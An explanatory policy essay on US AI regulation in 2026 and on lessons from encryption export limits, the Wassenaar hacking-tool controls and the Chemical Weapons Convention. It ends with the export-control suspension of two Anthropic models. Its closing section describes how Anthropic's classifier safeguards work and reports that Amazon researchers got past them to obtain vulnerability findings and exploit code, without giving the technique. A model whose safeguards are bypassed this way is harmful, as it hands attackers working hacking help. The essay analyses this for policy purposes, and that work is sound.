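*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, deals with both capability and misuse. On the capability side, it gives the most technical decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. The director decides which models are good enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests that the order told agencies to develop within 60 days.

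But this decision has few legal consequences for the developer. The order asks agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that an earlier draft sought access up to 90 days before release. The final order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release.

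The NSA probably has better hacking expertise than any other regulator discussed here, but outsiders can't check classified tests. If the agency used a poor harness or scored cheating in a misleading way, independent researchers couldn't find out.

The part on misuse directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on computer fraud, identity fraud and wire fraud rather than new ones. More convictions might show that this works against ordinary criminals, though perhaps not against state-backed groups like GTG-1002.

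The order also directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help defenders by making security tools more accessible to operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, and by giving them access to covered models where appropriate. A hospital that is not among a developer's early customers could benefit if it has staff who can use the model and fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

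The administration did not rely only on voluntary measures. The same month, it used export-control law, which is binding, to restrict two Anthropic models.

In September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These entity-based commitments have no legal force, so a company that breaks them risks little more than damage to its reputation.

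### Bills in Congress

The bill closest to the state laws is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. Its basic duties would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Stricter duties would apply to those that also have revenues above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also need continuous assessment by private verifiers licensed by the government.

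Unlike SB 53, the bill would let the government suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary of commerce could do so after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as the model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

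The secretary could issue a provisional order for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. These rules sensibly limit the harm from a mistaken ban, but the department would still have to judge what a model can do, perhaps within days.

According to Trahan's summary, officials could also raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by making new rules. The summary mentions no power to lower them, so Congress might have to pass another law if cheaper training made dangerous capabilities possible below the thresholds.

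The bill has changed since July. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might advance the bill without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

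Two Democrats and a Republican have outlined a similar bill, the SAFE AI Act, with mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. It too would let states go further, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

Anthropic has drafted a bill of its own. Under the bill, as described in the law firm Baker Botts's *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and no other federal agency could suspend one. A judge would be a useful check on a badly informed official, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in this clause because the government had restricted two of the company's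 models in June.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined broader legislation. It would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests, and might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Other proposals focus on the company or on liability. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's framework would require every AI company to hold a public charter, renewed every ten years, and Congress would approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more. Broadband Breakfast pointed out in *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) that the framework doesn't define an "AI company". A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking,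 as Crowell & Moring noted in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would leave much of the technical judgement to courts, after the harm has occurred.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The most restrictive of these proposals is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar. It would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before release, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban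 artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The ban is based purely on capability, so what it covers depends largely on how it defines superintelligence, and published accounts of the definition differ. The sponsors' summary covers a system that can *match or exceed* human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, they described AI that *exceeds* human performance across *most* domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. Crowell & Moring list more specific criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut it down.

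These differences could decide whether the ban applies to existing models. Some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, can already break into secured systems, and the ban would cover them at once if that ability alone were enough. If a system had to exceed people in most domains, officials would need to choose the domains, the human experts to compare it with and the harness, and a developer's liberty could depend on those choices. The more specific criteria would be easier to test, but a system could have the dangerous abilities they describe without being superintelligent.

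The sponsors would give these judgements to a new cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers. The agency would also monitor frontier systems throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. No existing agency in the United States or the EU has such a demanding task.

The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of September 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Trump can veto what they pass. He told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence".

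## What did earlier controls on dual-use technology do to security?

Most AI laws are too new to have measurable effects, but governments have restricted other dual-use technology for decades. Opponents of new restrictions often cite two failures. US limits on exported encryption left websites open to attack long after the limits ended, and a 2013 agreement on hacking tools accidentally covered people who repair software. The Chemical Weapons Convention has done better, though it has had serious failures too.

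### Key length as a legal threshold

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank customers, but it can also hide a terrorist's plans. For much of the 20th century, US law treated it as a munition that companies needed a licence to export. Officials wanted a simple way to decide which products were safe to export, and they chose key length. In 1992, the NSA agreed with the software industry that mass-market programs could get quick approval if they used certain ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits.

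A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tries a million keys a second would try them all in about 13 days and, on average, find the right one in half that time. Each extra bit doubles the number of values, so the 128-bit keys that companies could sell to Americans have 2^88 times as many, far too many for any computer to try. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations.

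Browsers also need to agree on a key with websites they have never contacted. One method, RSA, uses a large number that is the product of two primes, and anyone who can find the primes can break it. Finding them is much faster than trying every possible key, so RSA needs far longer numbers to be equally secure. The export rules capped them at 512 bits, or about 155 decimal digits. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) note in *A Messy State of the Union* that researchers first factored an RSA number of this size in 1999 and that doing so now takes only hours.

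According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), the 512-bit limit was meant to keep keys strong enough for everyday use but weak enough for the US government to break. As a legal threshold, key length was better than anything legislators have found for AI, because it was exact, easy to check and closely related to how hard the encryption was to break. But a fixed length provided less security as computers and algorithms improved, and by 1997 a graduate student could break a key that only the NSA could have broken in 1992.

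### Weak modes that outlived the law

To comply with US export rules, the designers of SSL and its successor TLS, the protocols that secure connections between browsers and websites, included deliberately weak "export-grade" modes. A browser and a server are meant to use the strongest mode they both support, so the weak modes should have done no harm once both sides had something better. The United States relaxed its rules in 2000 and a later version of TLS dropped the weak modes, but many servers continued to accept them.

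In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK that took advantage of this. Suppose a customer connects to her bank over café wifi that an attacker controls. The attacker requests an export-grade key from the bank's server and passes it on to her browser. The browser didn't request a weak key and should reject it, but a bug made many browsers accept it. Once the attacker has factored the key, he can read or change whatever she sends. Many servers used the same weak key for days, which gave an attacker plenty of time to factor it.

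In May, researchers announced Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. FREAK depended on bugs in particular browsers, but Logjam came from a flaw in TLS itself. The server signed its reply to prove it was genuine, but the signature didn't cover which mode the server had chosen, so an attacker could pass off a weak reply as an ordinary one.

Diffie-Hellman relies on a large prime number, and most servers shared the same few primes. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that 92% of the popular sites that accepted the export-grade mode used one of two 512-bit primes. After a week of computing on each prime, they could typically break an individual connection in 70 seconds.

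Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily to count the servers vulnerable to FREAK. The table compares their results with those for Logjam. A "trusted" server has an identity certificate that browsers accept.

| Share of servers open to attack | Trusted servers | Secure sites among the million most popular |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK, 3 March 2015 | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| FREAK, about a week later | 6.5% | 8.5% |
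| Logjam, March 2015 | 3.4% | 8.4% |

The figure of 36.7% fell quickly because a few companies were responsible for most of it. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *Attack of the week* (2015) that most of the affected servers seemed to belong to content delivery networks such as Akamai, which host copies of other companies' websites, and that these networks were already removing the weak modes. Popular sites that ran their own servers were slower to fix them. A week after the announcement, the sites that still accepted export-grade keys included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission, so the government's own websites had a weakness that it had designed for foreigners.

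These figures measure how many servers were exposed, and neither paper reports that criminals had used the attacks. An attacker also needed control of the network and, for FREAK, a victim with a vulnerable browser, although these included Safari, Internet Explorer and some versions of Chrome. The scans don't support a claim as strong as the one security expert Katie Moussouris made in 2026, that the encryption limits had "sparked a wildfire of global exploitation". She cited the limits to argue against restricting Anthropic's models in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

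The export rules were only partly to blame. They are the reason the weak modes existed, but engineers kept those modes for 15 years after the law changed. In the original 2015 version of their paper, Adrian and colleagues traced the more common of the two primes to Apache, a popular web server program, which introduced it in 2005, five years after the United States relaxed its rules. They also estimated that a government could afford to break a few 1024-bit primes that were widely shared, though no export rule had required anyone to share them. Breaking one would let the government eavesdrop on 18% of popular secure sites, and breaking a second would let it read traffic to 66% of one common type of virtual private network.

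### Did the government know what it was doing?

The NSA understood encryption at least as well as anyone outside it, so ignorance of the mathematics can't explain the export limits. Officials had also heard the objections. In January 1996, seven leading cryptographers and computer scientists warned that 40-bit keys offered virtually no protection. They recommended at least 75 bits, or 90 for anything that had to stay secret for 20 years. The government kept its limits because it wanted to read foreign messages, and it accepted weaker security for other people as a result.

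It is hard to say whether the export limits on encryption did more harm than good, because the benefits are mostly secret. Anyone determined to get strong encryption could get it. Supporters of the encryption program PGP legally exported its source code as a printed book, which volunteers in Europe scanned into a computer. But most people use whatever comes with their software, so the limits probably let the NSA read a good deal of traffic it would otherwise have missed. Some of that intelligence may have prevented attacks or helped diplomats.

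Export controls on encryption weakened security for people who had no say in the decision. Netscape offered a browser with strong encryption to Americans and one with weak encryption to everybody else, but many Americans ended up with the weak one because it was easier to download. Officials may not have foreseen that the weak modes would remain in other people's software for decades. Even someone who knew a great deal about ciphers could have missed this, because predicting it required understanding how engineers maintain old code.

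The encryption case suggests that expert regulators can harm security when their agency's job is to break into systems, though it is poor evidence that ignorant regulators harm it. The US order of June 2026 creates a similar conflict of interest by having the NSA decide which AI models are dangerously good at hacking. The agency is well qualified to judge that, but it also has an interest in keeping good hacking tools for itself.

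### The definition that caught defenders

Ignorance caused much more of the damage in the second case, the Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on tools for "intrusion software". The Arrangement is a group of states, 41 of them in 2015, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and then control their export under their own laws. They added the tools to the list in December 2013. Several governments were worried about companies that sold spying software to repressive regimes. One such product, FinFisher, had been used in attacks on activists from Bahrain.

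Under the definition, intrusion software is designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path so that the program runs instructions from outside. The drafters controlled the systems and software used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology required to develop it. They deliberately left out the intrusion software itself, so that a traveller with an infected laptop would not need a licence.

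The definition of intrusion software describes how an attack works, so it can also cover attacks that defenders write to demonstrate flaws. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a serious flaw in a German company's software. To convince the company, she writes a short program that gets past the software's protections and makes it run her instructions, then explains how she did it. Her explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so she might need an export licence to send it. Export rules generally exempt published information, so she could publish the details without a licence, even though she might need one to report the flaw privately to the company that could fix it.

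Incident response had the same problem. A company that discovers a break-in often needs to send samples of the attacker's code, and an analysis of how it works, to specialists in several countries within hours, but a licence could take weeks. Even discussing the code with a foreign colleague in the same American office could count as an export.

Moussouris, who later served on the US delegation of technical experts, wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the 2013 wording had inadvertently covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. She has a stake in the subject because she runs a company that helps organisations handle reports of security flaws, but the text of the US draft supports her claim.

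The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that handles export controls, published that draft in the Federal Register on 20 May 2015. It would have required a licence for exports to every country but Canada, with almost no exceptions. The bureau said explicitly that the rule covered penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. By default, it would deny a licence for any product that included or supported a *zero-day exploit*, which attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. It could also demand the relevant source code.

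The bureau expected to soften the rule's effect by issuing broad licences for some customers and countries. It would have looked favourably on exports to American companies' subsidiaries in most countries and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. But it admitted that "the impact of this rule is unknown to BIS". It asked companies how many more licences they would need, and whether the rule would harm legitimate research or make it harder to protect their own networks.

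The online copy of the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) records 264 comments, and security companies and researchers objected strongly to the draft. The government abandoned it and in 2016 went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate the wording.

### What the experts changed

The members agreed on the main changes in December 2017. Technical experts had obtained an exemption from the technology controls for *vulnerability disclosure* and *cyber incident response*. The new text defines vulnerability disclosure as finding, reporting or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for getting it fixed, in order to fix it. Incident response means sharing necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it.

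They also changed the vague words "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control". Many ordinary security products communicate with hostile software to study it, but few are built to direct it on someone else's computer. A further note excluded software that only delivers updates with the owner's permission, because an automatic update also makes a computer run instructions from outside.

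The exemptions depend on the sender's purpose and on who receives the information. An official applying them has to decide whether a piece of code went to someone who was going to fix the problem, not whether the code is dangerous. That requires some knowledge of how the industry handles flaws but little knowledge of code.

The United States took almost four more years to write its own rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) introduced a licence exception that allows exports to most destinations. The rule was meant to keep hacking tools from China, Russia and other countries that might misuse them, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021). It took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, and the bureau revised it again that May, according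 to Mondaq's *BIS revises export controls on cybersecurity items used for malicious cyber activity*.

Lawyers still found the result difficult. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) said the exception depended so heavily on the facts of each export that it would be useful only for a narrow set of exports. A large company can pay someone to work through those facts, but an independent researcher who wants to report a flaw may give up.

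The bad definition probably did little harm in the United States, because the 2015 draft never took effect, but other Wassenaar members had already adopted the 2013 wording. In 2015, HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Japan, where researchers were to win prizes for revealing new flaws, and blamed the difficulty of getting licences. That is one clear case of the rule discouraging useful work, but nobody seems to have measured how many flaws went unreported or how many attacks succeeded as a result. The Wassenaar controls mostly created a threat of delay, which is much harder to measure than the countable weakness left by the encryption limits.

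The controls may also have done some good. In 2016, Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a company that sold spying software to governments with poor human rights records. But licensing helps only when the licensing government wants to stop the sale. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, approved exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists, and better technical drafting would not have prevented that.

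### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons are an older example of the dual-use problem. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was, in effect, a misuse-based rule for states, because it banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let countries keep stockpiles. It didn't stop Iraq from using mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s.

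The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also bans developing, making and keeping chemical weapons. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The treaty therefore covers a new poison as soon as someone makes it as a weapon, even if nobody had thought of it when the treaty was written. That would include any of the 40,000 molecules that MegaSyn suggested.

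A ban based only on purpose would be hard to enforce, because inspectors can't see what a factory owner intends. The convention therefore also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much legitimate use they have:

- **Schedule 1** contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and VX. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection.
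- **Schedule 2** contains dangerous chemicals and ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts. Factories above certain thresholds must declare them and accept inspections.
- **Schedule 3** contains chemicals such as phosgene that industry makes in large quantities. The rules are lighter and the thresholds higher.

This is close to the tradeoff Anderljung and Hazell describe, since the restrictions tighten as the harm grows relative to the legitimate value. Defenders also keep access, because a laboratory is allowed to make small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks and antidotes.

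The treaty has its own technical body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its inspectors visit weapons sites and ordinary chemical plants, and it sends samples to independent laboratories that must pass regular proficiency tests. The diplomats who negotiated the treaty also had help from people who understood the industry, and before they finished, several governments held trial inspections at chemical plants to find out whether inspectors could do their job without exposing trade secrets.

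By July 2023, member countries had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, under OPCW supervision. The United States finished 16 years after its original deadline. The treaty was not the only reason for the destruction. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks, and their armies had little use for chemical weapons when they also had nuclear ones.

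Syria is the worst failure of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it kept part of its programme secret and went on using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Chlorine isn't on the convention's lists of controlled chemicals, because water companies and factories need too much of it, but using it as a weapon was plainly illegal because the convention also bans any toxic chemical intended for that purpose.

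The inspectors failed despite having enough expertise. They identified the chemicals, found gaps in Syria's declarations and named those responsible. But Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to shield Syria, and in 2017 ended a joint investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for another sarin attack. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but no member has done so.

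The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists did not include Russia's Novichok nerve agents in 2018, when attackers used one against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, although Western governments had known about them since the 1990s. Members added them in 2019. As with chlorine, using them as weapons was already illegal, but inspectors had no routine way to look for an unlisted chemical.

### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

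Encryption mainly protects people, so weakening it directly damaged security. An AI model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so restricting it might make people safer or less safe, depending on which group loses more. A restriction on a model that runs on its developer's servers is also easier to reverse. The developer can change a filter for every customer at once, whereas removing export-grade encryption meant changing millions of servers that belonged to other people. But lifting the restriction would not fix any flaws that defenders had failed to find while it was in place.

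The encryption limits are a closer parallel to compute thresholds. Both use a number as a proxy for something else, and technical progress changes what the number means. A legislature that sets such a number should probably give it an expiry date, and check that products built to comply with it don't stay in use after it expires.

The Wassenaar controls are a more direct comparison because they concerned the same work that worries governments about AI models today. A rule against models that can write attack code would have the same problem as the 2013 definition, because defenders often need attack code to prove that a flaw is real or that a repair works. An exemption for people who repair software would help, but it would be harder to apply to a model than to an email. A researcher who emails a report to a software company knows who the recipient is and what their job is, but often the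 only evidence of how a model's user will use an answer is what the user says. Developers could check their customers' identities instead, although small hospitals and independent researchers might struggle to qualify.

The chemical treaty is the most attractive model for regulating AI and the hardest to copy. Its inspectors can weigh a chemical, measure a factory's capacity and watch workers burn a stockpile. They could not physically measure a dangerous AI capability, and destroying one copy of a model's weights doesn't show whether other copies remain. The worst chemicals also have almost no peaceful use, so banning them disrupts little legitimate work. Help with making a nerve agent has similarly little peaceful use, and an AI developer could refuse it to nearly everyone. Finding software flaws is more like making phosgene, because too many people need to do it for a ban to make sense.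 For phosgene, the treaty requires large producers to declare what they have and let inspectors in.

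## What happened when the United States restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had once used the same legal tool against strong encryption. The controls lasted 18 days and applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. Officials feared that hackers could get around Fable 5's safeguards, while many security experts thought the government had mistaken ordinary defensive work for a threat. The dispute is hard to settle because the research that prompted the order is unpublished, and much of what the public knows about it comes from Anthropic or people Anthropic consulted.

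### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme that had already given about 200 organisations access to an earlier Mythos model.

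The most important safeguards in Fable 5 are *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Fable 5 then passes the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model.

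A *jailbreak* is a technique for getting around safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor one gets an answer that the classifiers would have blocked only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. It also says that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

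### From a phone call to an order

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities in code and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) bases this account on two people familiar with Amazon. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that Thursday evening or the next morning.

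Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. The Decoder reported that the 90-minute deadline came after the formal order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Both sides could be telling the truth if Amodei refused because he thought officials had shown him too little evidence.

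The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline. Fable 5 had been public for three days.

### The legal basis

The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists two legal grounds. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will use the technology.

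Lawyers disagreed about whether this was enough. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress and the department had not designed these powers for models that the public uses over the internet. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raised the more basic question of whether a company exports anything when someone abroad prompts its model and gets a reply. The model's weights stay on the company's servers, and only the reply is sent abroad.

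On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the 2018 act's requirements for consultation and public notice, and what evidence it had of a military intelligence risk. They also asked who had done the technical evaluation, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem.

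### Why a bar on foreigners affected everyone

As with the Wassenaar controls, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, called a *deemed export*. The order therefore covered a German engineer in San Francisco as well as one in Berlin, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by shutting off access for everyone. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka noted the irony that a company that had given its users less privacy by collecting their nationality data could have limited the damage. But that data might not have helped much with business customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many companies build models into internal tools that send requests automatically.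 Foreign staff at an American company with a single account could be using the model through such a tool, perhaps without the company knowing.

Officials may have intended the worldwide shutdown. According to a news story described in a post on Backlist, a site that collects posts, Amodei told Lutnick that the ban meant Anthropic couldn't offer the model at all, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Peter Swire, who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, also thought officials wanted to block Americans too and used export controls to do it. If these accounts are right, officials understood what the ban would do. The executive order that Trump had signed ten days earlier set up only voluntary testing, so it gave them no power to recall a model.

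### Why did the government act?

Sacks gave the fullest public defence. He said the bypass had got past the guardrails that kept Mythos's hacking abilities out of a consumer product, and that a flaw that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious. He pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

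Critics asked why the government had restricted only Anthropic's models if others could do the same work. An administration official told Axios that other models were not as capable as Mythos and so did not pose the same threat. The distinction is reasonable because a jailbreak is more worrying when the model is more dangerous. Researchers who get past a safeguard once may also find a way to get further, so officials that Friday could not be sure that Amazon had found the worst a jailbreak could do.

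Officials also worried about who could use Mythos. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to receive access, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to The Washington Post, whose reporting Herrera and Nolan summarise, one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such link. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

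Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. The broader worry about unauthorised access had some basis, because outsiders had reached the restricted model in April using information from a data breach. The suspicion about China would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5. The Amazon report was about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which doesn't in itself justify taking Mythos 5 away from vetted organisations that were supposed to have its hacking abilities.

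Amazon has said very little about its reasons. A spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 at the White House's request or on its own initiative. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire, so it had a strong financial reason not to exaggerate the problem. No public account shows that Jassy asked for or expected a ban.

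Some outside experts supported the order, or at least the reasoning behind it. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, writing as an export attorney, found the government's case persuasive. She argued that if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later, because officials can lift a suspension but can't undo access that has already happened. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, agreed that export restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be justified. But in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, he objected that this one lacked clear rules and consistent standards, and questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had motivated it.

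### What did the Amazon report show?

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, which would make it minor in Anthropic's terms. When it later tested other models, several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that it named as having tried the exploit demonstration reproduced it, including the small and relatively weak Claude Haiku 4.5.

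The company had a strong financial incentive to reach this conclusion. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its first statement also made the finding sound milder than its later one did. On 12 June, the company described a technique that had identified a few minor, previously known flaws. It did not mention the exploit code until 30 June.

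Anthropic sent the report to Katie Moussouris, the security expert who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar rules on hacking tools. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She wrote on the Luta Security site that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They then needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing fixes. She called this ordinary defence, since security teams have to find flaws, fix them and check the fixes. In her view, no developer could remove this ability without making the model worse at protecting software.

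According to Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*, Moussouris told TechCrunch that the researchers' method did bypass the safeguards, but that other models often needed no bypass because they would answer a direct request. She and Sacks therefore agreed that the safeguards had failed, but disagreed about whether the resulting output was dangerous.

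In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, explained why the same output could alarm one expert and reassure another. He said the White House seemed to have been worried by the model's ability to write a *proof of concept*, a demonstration that a flaw is real, which can help an attacker plan a break-in or a defender understand what needs fixing. But only the Mythos models, he said, could turn such demonstrations into complete attacks without human help, and Amazon had not claimed to have gotten Fable 5 to do so.

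This is good evidence that the particular output was not very dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the safeguards, because getting past them reveals a weakness even if the output does little harm. Anthropic said the same technique could not have produced something more dangerous, and the government has not published anything that shows otherwise. But Anthropic's comparison can't settle whether that is true, because testing whether GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws doesn't measure how hard it would be to get Fable 5 to do something worse.

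### The open letter

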